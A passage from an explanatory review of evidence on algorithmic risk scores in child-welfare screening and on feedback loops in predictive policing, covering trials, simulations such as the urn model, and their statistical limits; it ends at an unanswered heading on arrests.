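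A rough calculation shows how much the investigations would have had to achieve. Teams screened out about 70% of children. If x is the change in the harm index among the other 30%, then

0.70 × (−0.06) + 0.30 × x = −0.05,

which gives x ≈ −0.03. But moving riskier children into the investigated group should have raised that group's prospective harm by about 0.14, since 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.30 × 0.14. Investigations would therefore have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per investigated child than they did without the score. That is a large effect, given that children removed to foster care scored only 0.46 higher on the index than other children. The margins of error allow for a much smaller one.

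The teams' notes indicate that the score may have changed what they discussed. With the score available, 63% of notes mentioned siblings or custody, compared with 59% without it, and 69% contained words about timing and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", compared with 65%. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's past, so staff could give more attention to information the model did not have, such as what was new in the allegation. The benefit was concentrated in cases where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or talked for at least 15 minutes.

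This explanation is plausible, but the changes in wording are small. The score may instead have helped by prompting the team to talk about the family's history, and a reminder without a number might have worked as well. For 11% of the children whose scores should have been available, staff tried to see the score and couldn't, and these children fared about the same as those whose scores were hidden. That suggests the number itself mattered, but the interval for this group is wide enough to include the full benefit. Adding a third group of families, whose teams received only a reminder to discuss the history, would have been a better test.

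No one could have predicted this result from the score's accuracy alone. An analyst who knew that the AUC was 0.76 might have assumed that staff would investigate more high-scoring children, then estimated how much harm those investigations would prevent. Staff did not investigate more of these children, so the analyst would have been wrong about how the score reduced harm, if it did so at all. The analyst would also have had no reason to expect more discussion of custody.

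### Testing the score on children whose scores nobody saw

The model also scored children in the control group, but staff could not see those scores. Because the scores could not influence decisions about these children, later outcomes provide a clean test of how well the scores predict. Children with higher scores had more harm-related hospital visits and more removals from home, and investigators who visited rated them as being at higher risk.

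Some of these children still received investigations and services, so their outcomes show the risk under the agency's ordinary practice without the score rather than untreated risk. Teams investigated about the same share of children at every score, so the rise in harm with the score can't be the result of more investigations at this stage detecting more harm among high-scoring children. The agency may still have watched some of those children more closely because of earlier reports.

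The same test on children whose scores were available to the teams would have made the score look like a weaker predictor of harm. Among screened-out children with a score of 20, the harm index was nearly 0.6 above average when the score was hidden and only about 0.1 above average when it was available. The difference of 0.46 is significant only at the 10% level. If the difference is real, the score was partly self-negating because it helped the teams notice which of these children needed an investigation.

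### Race, income and an algorithm-only rule

Grimon and Mills also report that the score narrowed racial and economic gaps, but this evidence is much weaker. The sample included only 170 Black children. When scores were hidden, teams investigated Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with the same score. The difference was 43 points among children with below-average scores, and nearly all of it disappeared when the score was available. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and the result was not significant in the preregistered version of the analysis. Across all scores, the racial gap in investigations narrowed by an estimated 13 points, with an interval from a narrowing of 34 points to a widening of 8.

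The harm index fell by 0.07 among children in families receiving food assistance and by 0.01 among others. It fell by 0.27 among Black children and by 0.04 among the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.17 and 0.55). Earlier versions of the paper reported strong statistical evidence of narrower gaps in harm, but that result came from an error in how the statistical software combined the results. The current estimates are compatible with the score having helped disadvantaged children most or having made no difference to the gaps.

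The law required staff to make the final decision, so the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead used data on the children whose scores had been hidden to simulate a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the child's actual outcome when the rule and the staff agreed. They assumed that children whom only the staff investigated would have been no worse off without the investigation, and they tried a range of possible benefits for children whom only the rule would have investigated.

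Even under an assumption that favours the algorithm, staff who could see the score did about as well as the rule or better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Following the rule would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the staff did. Requiring an investigation at a score of 20, as in some versions of Allegheny's high-risk protocol, might have caught serious harm when staff could not see the score. It would have added little once they could, because the high-scoring children they then screened out were doing almost as well as the average child.

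### A score available only in the morning

Another large county, in the western United States, introduced a similar tool in December 2021. This tool also had an AUC of 0.76 and predicted removal within two years without using the current allegation. Because of a technical constraint, staff could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to study the tool's effect. Vaithianathan's research centre develops such tools, including the one in the Colorado trial.

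Their full dataset has about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report. They conclude that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk children, had no effect for higher-risk children, and shifted some low-risk cases to a less intrusive form of assessment. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded.

The design is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The paper describes a difference-in-differences comparison, which would measure how the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but its discussion of limitations says that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The main regressions use between about 6,800 and 22,800 observations. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were the same. Without reliable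 figures from before the launch, it is hard to know how large that gap would have been without the tool. Morning and afternoon teams also received different mixes of reports.

The results also depend on whether the researchers compare cases by use of the tool or by its availability. The screen-in rate is about 9 percentage points lower in the low and medium risk categories when staff used the tool than when they did not, with little change at higher risk. But staff chose when to use it, so these cases may differ in other ways. When the tool was available, whether or not staff used it, the rate is about 4 points lower in the two lowest categories and about 5 points higher in the high category. The evidence for fewer low-risk investigations is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for no change at higher risk.

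Staff used the tool more often over time even as its measured effect shrank. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have begun to ignore the scores or learned from them, or that the model may have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic. If staff had learned which histories led to high scores, they could have applied that knowledge in the afternoon too. The gap between the sessions would then shrink even though the tool was still influencing decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff could have learned so much so quickly, but the data are not enough to rule it out.

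The screen displayed five risk categories, coloured from green to red, so the researchers could use a regression discontinuity design like the one in Wisconsin. They found no effect at most of the category boundaries. But children just inside the red "very high" category were more likely to be investigated than those just below it, in orange, although their risks were nearly the same. At the bottom of the scale, moving from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced investigations. The colours themselves may therefore have had some influence, mainly at the extremes.

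### What caseworkers said about the scores

An earlier trial in Douglas County, Colorado, randomly gave some screening teams access to a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings recorded during that trial, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Here too, caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they tended to say that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors, or that it lacked information about the circumstances.

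The researchers found only two cases in which a caseworker changed a decision because of a high score. They found no opposition to the tool on principle. Staff were willing to consult it but usually trusted their own judgement more, much as Allegheny's screeners had when a software fault produced wrong scores.

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who ran the Douglas County trial, also co-wrote the transcript study, in which they and their coauthors describe the trial's effect on decisions as unexpectedly modest. The trial was better suited to studying decisions than later harm. According to Grimon and Mills, the lottery decided whether the teams meeting on a given day saw scores, so a family that was reported again entered a new draw. If each draw was a coin toss, a family with three reports had a 7 in 8 chance that at least one team would see its score. Over time,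 teams would have seen scores for most frequently reported families, leaving few others to compare them with. The Colorado trial avoided this problem by keeping each family in its original group.

Transcripts can also miss some of a score's influence. They show when someone says that a score changed their mind, but a team that asks one more question about custody after seeing the score may never say why. The recordings were also made soon after Douglas County introduced its tool, when staff were still getting used to it. Eiermann and colleagues argue that the habit of discounting scores limits how much such tools can achieve. This explains well why decisions rarely follow the score, but it doesn't rule out the kind of indirect benefit that Grimon and Mills describe.

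### Do the results conflict?

The findings about decisions mostly agree. In the Colorado trial, access to a score did not lead staff to investigate many more high-scoring families. In the county with morning scores, any such increase was small and depended on the method, and in Douglas County staff seldom changed their minds. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at whether investigations followed the scores, they too would have reported almost no effect. Neither the study of morning scores nor the transcript study measured injuries in hospital records, so neither could have shown whether the scores produced the benefit found in the Colorado trial.

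The Colorado benefit may also have been partly or wholly due to chance. The interval for the harm index almost reaches zero, and no second trial has yet confirmed the result with hospital records. However, the fall in the worst cases amounts to less than 1% of children, so a few changed decisions could have produced it if they concerned the right children. Linking hospital records to the other counties' data would help settle the matter. Such tests seem worthwhile, since the Colorado tool cost only about $280,000 over its first two years.

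The results on timing are harder to reconcile. In the Colorado trial, the estimated benefit was similar for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the sample, whereas the effects of the morning scores faded. But the estimates for each quarter of the sample are imprecise, and the children who entered last weren't followed long enough to show whether the benefit lasted. All families became eligible for scores when the trial ended, so the original comparison can't measure the long-term effect.

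Decisions have followed scores more closely later in the process. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score during investigations. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

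Supervisors at this stage decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and they may have more freedom to act on a family's history than teams screening a new allegation. Their response also shows how a score's apparent accuracy can depend on the records used to test it. If an agency tested such a score against foster-care placements, the extra placements of high-scoring children would make it look more accurate, as a self-fulfilling prediction does. Testing it against later reports would make it look less accurate if those reports fell most among the same children. Fewer reports may mean less maltreatment, but a child in foster care also has different adults around to notice and report it.

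Studies across many counties are less detailed. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that introducing scores during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by about 1%. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data, found that adopting screening algorithms did not increase investigations but substantially reduced the share that confirmed maltreatment. It attributes this to staff deferring to the algorithm under time pressure.

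That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the flat investigation rates in the Colorado trial and with the Douglas County caseworkers who departed from the scores after discussing cases. Fewer confirmations could also mean that staff chose cases badly, that investigators demanded more evidence, or that less maltreatment occurred. National records of agency decisions can't show which of these happened. Average effects also don't show how individual workers respond. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to screen in reports with the same score and similar characteristics. A county that replaces experienced staff with new recruits may therefore get a different result from the same tool.

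## Simulated feedback between crime forecasts and police patrols

When police patrol the places with the highest risk scores, they may find more crime there, and the new records are then used to make the next forecast. The best-known studies of this loop are computer simulations and mathematical proofs. They show what would happen under stated assumptions and do not measure the effects of any system a police department has used.

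### From past incidents to patrols

Much of this research concerns PredPol, a forecasting program sold by a company of the same name. The program uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It divides a city into boxes about 150 metres (500 feet) on a side and estimates a crime rate for each. The formula, which Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested with police, comes from models of earthquake aftershocks:

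λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in a box at time t, and μ is the box's steady background rate. The sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime, where tᵢ is the time of that crime, θ is the number of further crimes it is expected to trigger, and ω sets how fast the increase fades. If μ is 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday adds 0.018 and almost doubles the box's rate, while one ten days ago adds 0.007.

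The program then ranks the boxes and gives officers the top few. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham (2018) writes that a police division with three patrol cars might receive three to six boxes, and that the program typically updates its estimates every shift. Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, lists four ways police learn of a burglary: someone calls them, an officer notices a sign such as a broken window, an officer sees the burglary happening, or an officer finds stolen goods during a stop.

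Researchers distinguish reported incidents, which come from the public, from discovered incidents, which officers find themselves. Patrols mainly affect discovered incidents, because an officer usually has to be nearby to find one, while a call can come from anywhere in the city. Burglary victims often call the police, but drug possession rarely has a victim to report it, so drug records depend more on where officers look.

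### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used drug crime to test what PredPol's published algorithm would do with skewed records. To estimate drug crime without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, and calculated the likely number of drug users in each part of the city.

Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents there were non-white and had low incomes. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups.

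These ratios involve no feedback, because the patrols in this part of the study did not change the records. The algorithm reproduced the existing pattern. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac raised the number of crimes observed in each targeted location by 20% and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other locations then grew more than it had without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption, and nobody had measured how many more drug crimes an extra patrol would find.

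The comparison with the health survey also has weaknesses. It assumes that drug crime occurs where users live, although people also use drugs elsewhere and dealers may work far from home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often at home. Applying a national survey to single neighbourhoods adds error, but probably not enough to explain a 200-fold difference. The feedback simulation does not depend on the survey.

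Oakland never used these forecasts. The city budgeted $158,400 for PredPol but cancelled the contract, partly because an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime, according to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*.

### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each past incident, labelled with its neighbourhood. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the neighbourhood on the label and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball with the same label. The share of A balls is therefore both the forecast for A and the chance that the officer goes there.

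Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each kind, and a visit to either neighbourhood has a 50% chance of finding a crime. Five days might go like this.

| Day | A balls | B balls | Chance of visiting A | Officer visits | Crime found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A | No |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | B | No |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A | Yes |
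| 6 | 4 | 1 | 80% | | |

The department now sends its officer to A four days out of five, although crime is equally common in both places. B was just as likely to have come out ahead.

More data will not necessarily correct the mistake. If the crime rates are equal, the share of A balls settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the starting numbers of A and B balls. With one ball of each kind at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With many balls, the final share stays close to the starting one. In one comparison, Ensign and colleagues use an Oakland neighbourhood with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7. If crime were equally common in both, the second would on average keep receiving about 1% of the patrols indefinitely. The feedback would preserve the imbalance in the old records but would not, on average, worsen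 it.

Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If x is the share of A balls, the chance that the next ball added is an A ball is

0.10x / [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)].

When x is 50%, this comes to 47.6%, so the share of A balls tends to fall. The share can stay constant only if the formula equals x, which happens only at 0% and 100%, so it tends to fall from any value in between. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem about urns to prove that B's share approaches 100% with certainty, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

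The proof describes the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. Without chance variation, the ratio of B balls to A balls grows each day by a proportion of about (0.11 − 0.10)/n, where n is the number of balls in the urn, so growth slows as the urn fills. If the urn started with ten balls of each kind, B's share would take about 37 years of daily visits to reach 60% and almost nine billion years to reach 90%. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would reach 90% in about 13 years. With rates of 10% and 11%, early luck would matter far more than the difference in crime during any period a police department could care about.

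PredPol gives old crimes less weight, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which every ball, representing a recorded incident, had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Removing balls speeds up the feedback because each new ball changes the proportions more when the urn holds fewer of them. Using the Oakland data, they compared the neighbourhood with the most recorded drug incidents to each of two others. Within 1,000 simulated days, almost all patrols were going to the top neighbourhood, although it had only 56.7% of the pair's estimated drug use in one comparison and 61.0% in the other.

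PredPol's own algorithm gave less clear-cut results than the urn model. Ensign and colleagues ran 300 simulations of one year each, retraining the algorithm on the latest 180 days of incidents. The patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct values. Later writers sometimes fail to distinguish the urn model from the algorithm. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), for example, treats the urn result as proof that using PredPol intensifies hot spots wherever crime is uneven.

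Whether sending every patrol to B is a mistake depends on what the department wants. If it wants to find as many crimes as possible, it should send the officer to B every day, because an officer finds an average of 11 crimes in 100 visits to B and 10 in 100 visits to A. Ensign and colleagues assume that each neighbourhood's share of patrols should match its share of crime. They justify this by imagining a department with exactly enough officers to stop all crime. Real departments have fewer, and might reasonably prefer to send them where they prevent the most harm, or to guarantee every neighbourhood some protection. The urn cannot reliably achieve any of these aims, because when the rates are equal it may settle on almost any division of patrols.

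### Discounting what patrols find

The urn goes wrong because a neighbourhood that receives more visits supplies more records. Ensign and colleagues correct this by drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime. The department adds the new record only if the second ball names the other neighbourhood. If x is again the share of A balls, the chances of adding a ball on a given day become

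A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

where λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit. Both expressions contain x(1 − x), so it cancels when one is divided by the other, leaving λ_A/λ_B. New balls therefore arrive in proportion to the crime rates, whatever is already in the urn. With rates of 10% and 11%, B's share now approaches 52.4%.

Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The records then show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. It could also keep every record and divide each area's count by its share of visits, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

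When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input in this way, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct shares. They did not need to change the algorithm, so a department could in principle apply the correction to software it bought. The forecasts were still noisy, and in the example above the filter discards 82 of the 100 discoveries.

The correction also requires every neighbourhood to have some chance of a visit, and the department to know that chance. The simulations chose neighbourhoods by a lottery weighted by predicted crime, but a ranked list gives boxes below the cut-off no chance of selection. Reweighting cannot recover the missing crimes in boxes that officers never visit. A department using the correction would therefore have to send some patrols to randomly chosen boxes below the cut-off. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) offers another way to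 learn where to send patrols, and its algorithm quickly found a fair allocation in tests on Philadelphia crime records.

### Adding crimes that the public reports

Real forecasts also use reported incidents, which keep arriving from neighbourhoods that officers don't visit. Suppose the department gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight, and that reports accurately reflect crime in both places. On a day when the officer visits A, the urn gains both kinds of incident from A but only reports from B. Over many days, A's incidents arrive in proportion to λ_A(1 + x) and B's in proportion to λ_B(2 − x). The share of A balls settles where

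x/(1 − x) = (λ_A/λ_B) × (1 + x)/(2 − x).

If x is 60%, the fraction (1 + x)/(2 − x) is 1.6/1.4, so A's records are inflated by 14% relative to B's. The fraction equals 1 only when patrols are evenly divided. Solving the equation for the neighbourhoods above gives the following long-run patrol shares for the higher-crime neighbourhood.

| Comparison | Correct share | Discoveries only | Discoveries and reports |
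|---|---|---|---|
| Finds on 11% and 10% of visits | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland, top neighbourhood and second | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland, top neighbourhood and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Accurate reports therefore prevent the runaway result and leave an error of 1 to 5 percentage points in these examples. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains, but for crimes that victims usually report, the danger is much smaller than "runaway feedback" implies. To remove the remaining error, a department would have to apply the discount only to discovered incidents, so its records would have to show how each incident came to light.

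This calculation also assumes that patrols do not affect what the public reports. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites evidence that they might. In a study of 26 American cities, a 10% increase in police officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% rise in the reporting rate for household larceny. But in Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Police activity can therefore raise or lower the number of reports without any change in crime.

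### PredPol's reply, and deterrence

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. It used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft instead, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The makers of HunchLab, another forecasting program, also said they relied on victims' reports.

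HRDAG answered that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents without an arrest, and were much like PredPol's usual input. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare it with a health survey. Isaac also cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the company could predict drug crime. The emails show that the company offered such forecasts, but not that any department used them.

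MacDonald's objection still limits what we can learn about PredPol from the Oakland results. A program that forecasts burglaries from victims' calls has less feedback than one that forecasts drug offences from what officers find. In a Pittsburgh trial, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of hot spots. If officers find that little on patrol, they can add few records to the data used for the next forecast.

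Patrols may also prevent crime, which the basic urn leaves out. Suppose an area has 100 burglaries a month and the public reports 40. A patrol deters 20 of them, and the public reports 32 of the remaining 80. If officers also discover a quarter of the other 48, the records will contain 44 burglaries, more than before, although crime has fallen by a fifth. If officers discover only a tenth, the records will contain about 37. With these figures, recorded crime rises only if officers discover more than a sixth of the burglaries that the public doesn't report.

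The forecast could therefore be self-fulfilling for drug possession and self-negating for burglary, even with the same algorithm and patrols. *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) models the second case. A mugger gives up if an officer is nearby, so the department learns only about the crimes its patrols failed to deter. The patrolled streets then look safer than they would be without patrols, which is the opposite of the problem in the urn model. A correction that discounted records from patrolled streets would make the error worse.

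### Uneven reporting without any feedback

Using only victims' reports would exclude crimes that police discover themselves, but forecasts could still be biased if people in some areas report a smaller share of crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this with a simulation of Bogotá in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. In a survey of about 10,000 residents covering the first half of 2014, the share of crime victims who said they had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

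The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, then randomly deleted incidents according to each district's reporting rate. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the data. For each of the next 189 days, the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the most predicted crime. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times. Patrols in the simulation did not discover or deter crime.

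When the model had data on all crimes, it chose about the right number of cells as hot spots in every district. When it had only reported crimes, it moved hot spots from districts where people seldom called the police to those where they called more often. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city, at 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13%. On average, it received 20.4% of the hot spots it should have. Kennedy, with a reporting rate of 28%, received 126.1% of the hot spots it should have. A cell in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed at least 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be chosen as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the problem was not specific to PredPol's formula.

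To correct for unreported crime, a forecast for each district can be divided by the district's reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues found that this brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth but often put them in the wrong cells. Suppose a cell has three crimes and victims report 15% of crimes in its district. There is a 61% chance that nobody reports any of the three, and dividing zero reports by 0.15 still gives zero. Correcting the forecast for each cell would require a separate survey in hundreds of small areas.

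Bogotá's figures do not show which neighbourhoods lose out elsewhere. Brantingham cites American survey data in which white victims leave crimes unreported more often than Black and Hispanic victims do, but Isaac cites a long-running American study in which non-white victims were much less likely to report. Akpinar and colleagues found that the pattern depends on the type of crime and on who the victim and the offender are. Forecasts based on victims' reports could therefore lead police to send too few patrols to a minority neighbourhood or too many.

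Officers can introduce bias even after a victim has called. Brantingham argues that an officer prejudiced against a victim may record a burglary as trespassing, which lowers the predicted risk, while one prejudiced against a suspect may record a more serious offence. Prejudice against the same group can thus lead to too little policing of some crimes and too much of others.

### Models from 2024 to 2026

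Recent models combine more of these processes but still lack data on some. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) accounts for missing reports in its forecast. It treats crimes that victims don't report and crimes that officers don't record as one problem, because police forces almost never provide the data needed to separate them. *FairSense* (2025) adds patrols to the Bogotá simulation, so that officers sent to the 50 chosen cells discover more crime there. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares areas with similar crime records and flags those that look unusual. This can suggest where to check the records, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing.

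The most detailed comparison concerns Baltimore, where police began using forecasts in about 2018. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two simpler maps of crime density, one based on the past month and one on a longer history. The study ran each method for 300 simulated days in eight settings, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, reports from the public or none, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

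PredPol's algorithm led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But the match between its patrols and crime became more uneven across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month hot-spot map and in three with the longer one. A department that replaced the algorithm with an ordinary hot-spot map would therefore still have feedback between forecasts and patrols, and might start with a less fair allocation of police.

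The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes PredPol's algorithm used. With only aggravated assaults, patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods over time, but with all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Unlike in the urn model, the shift did not always continue in one direction, because a change in reported crime could draw patrols elsewhere. Semsar and colleagues therefore recommend that cities run such simulations on their own data before adopting a system.

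The simulation's results depend heavily on how much crime officers discover. One officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting each crime there that day, and four officers have a 94% chance. Real patrols probably discover far less, so the simulation may exaggerate the feedback. It also leaves out deterrence and gives every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate, which removes the bias found in the Bogotá study. It treats the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes, so any neighbourhood the police had overlooked before 2019 counts as safe from the start.

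## Crime forecasts in police field trials

The simulated loop can appear in a real police department only if officers follow the forecast, their patrols change crime or the recording of it, and the new records change the next forecast. Three field trials and a natural experiment, in which a policy change takes the place of random assignment, provide evidence on parts of this sequence.

### Did patrols follow the forecasts?

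The best-known trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day PredPol's algorithm and a police crime analyst separately mapped 20 boxes per shift as likely sites of burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two maps at random, and neither they nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues analysed 510 days of patrols, counting each division's days separately. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and three others held stock in it.

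Officers visited the boxes when they had time between calls. They logged an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes and 552 in the analyst's, a difference that could be due to chance. So patrols did follow the forecasts, about equally for both kinds of map.

Unlike the Los Angeles trial, in which every group of officers had a map, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) included a group that received no forecasts. The researchers assigned 20 police districts by lottery to four conditions, five to each. In the other three groups, HunchLab chose three boxes per district for each eight-hour shift, and officers heard about them at roll-call. One of these groups also had a marked car that patrolled only those boxes, and another had an unmarked car that did the same. The researchers tested forecasts of property crime in the summer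 of 2015, then reassigned the districts by lottery and tested forecasts of violent crime the following winter.

Philadelphia's police cars had no location tracking, so observers rode along on 101 shifts. The share of observed cars in the forecast areas was at least half during only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Some officers left to make an arrest or help a colleague, and some cars broke down.

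In Shreveport, Louisiana, police sent special operations officers to small areas that a model rated each month as likely to have property crime. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) compared districts using the forecasts with control districts. All the districts assigned to use the model did so as planned, according to the abstract published by NCJRS (2014), the US Justice Department's library service.

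The natural experiment took place in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added home and commercial burglary to the five types of incident that PredPol used for its daytime forecasts. PredPol kept computing the old forecasts, but officers no longer received them. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) compared boxes on the old list before the change with boxes on it afterwards, allowing for each box's recent crime and for trends in its district. The jurisdiction did not record where officers went, so the estimates show the effect of including a box in the forecasts officers received, whether or not they visited it.

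### Did crime fall?

Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4%. They fitted a line relating the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes:

crimes per day = division average − 0.00098 × minutes.

There was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 1% to about 14%. On the analyst's days, the reduction per minute of patrol was half as large and not statistically significant.

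However, the lottery decided only which map officers used each day, not how long they patrolled the boxes. Officers have more time for the boxes on days with fewer calls, so quiet days would combine long patrols with little crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. Comparing the algorithm's days with the analyst's avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, the published counts were 346 target crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the same number of analyst's days. The counts were 981 and 986 in Southwest, and 8.7 and 8.9 a day in North Hollywood. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days, which is compatible with a small benefit or none.

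Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm's patrols reduced crime more than the analyst's did. The table compares the Los Angeles results with the others. The intervals for Los Angeles and for Jabri's study are calculated from published counts or standard errors.

| Comparison | Change in recorded crime | 95% interval |
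|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, algorithm's days against analyst's days | −1% | −7% to +5% |
| Los Angeles, average patrol time against none, algorithm's days | −7.4% | −14% to −1% |
| Philadelphia property crime, marked car against no forecast | −31% | −73% to +78% |
| Philadelphia property crime, unmarked car against no forecast | +13% | −57% to +184% |
| Philadelphia property crime, roll-call only against no forecast | +11% | −57% to +175% |
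| Unnamed jurisdiction, boxes sent to officers against boxes not sent | −31% | −62% to 0% |

The 31% fall in property crime with marked cars in Philadelphia amounts to about 21 crimes, because the forecast areas in the five districts where police did not receive the forecasts had only 68 property crimes in three months. Violent crime was even rarer, with 24 cases in the comparable areas. It was higher in all three groups with forecasts than in the group without them, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

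Shreveport's evaluation found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts, and NCJRS lists low statistical power among the suggested reasons. Simple comparisons have often shown more favorable results. In Atlanta's 2013 pilot, crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones using PredPol and rose elsewhere, according to *What Works in American Policing*, an overview by the US think tank R Street. The department then expanded the software citywide, although two zones are too few to rule out a coincidence.

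Jabri's estimate is the best evidence that sending patrols to forecast boxes deters crime. Counting each box once per shift, serious crime fell by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes sent to officers, compared with an average of 9.3. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so it did not seem to move next door. But the interval only just excludes zero, and the result comes from one jurisdiction.

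### Did police record more offences or make more arrests?

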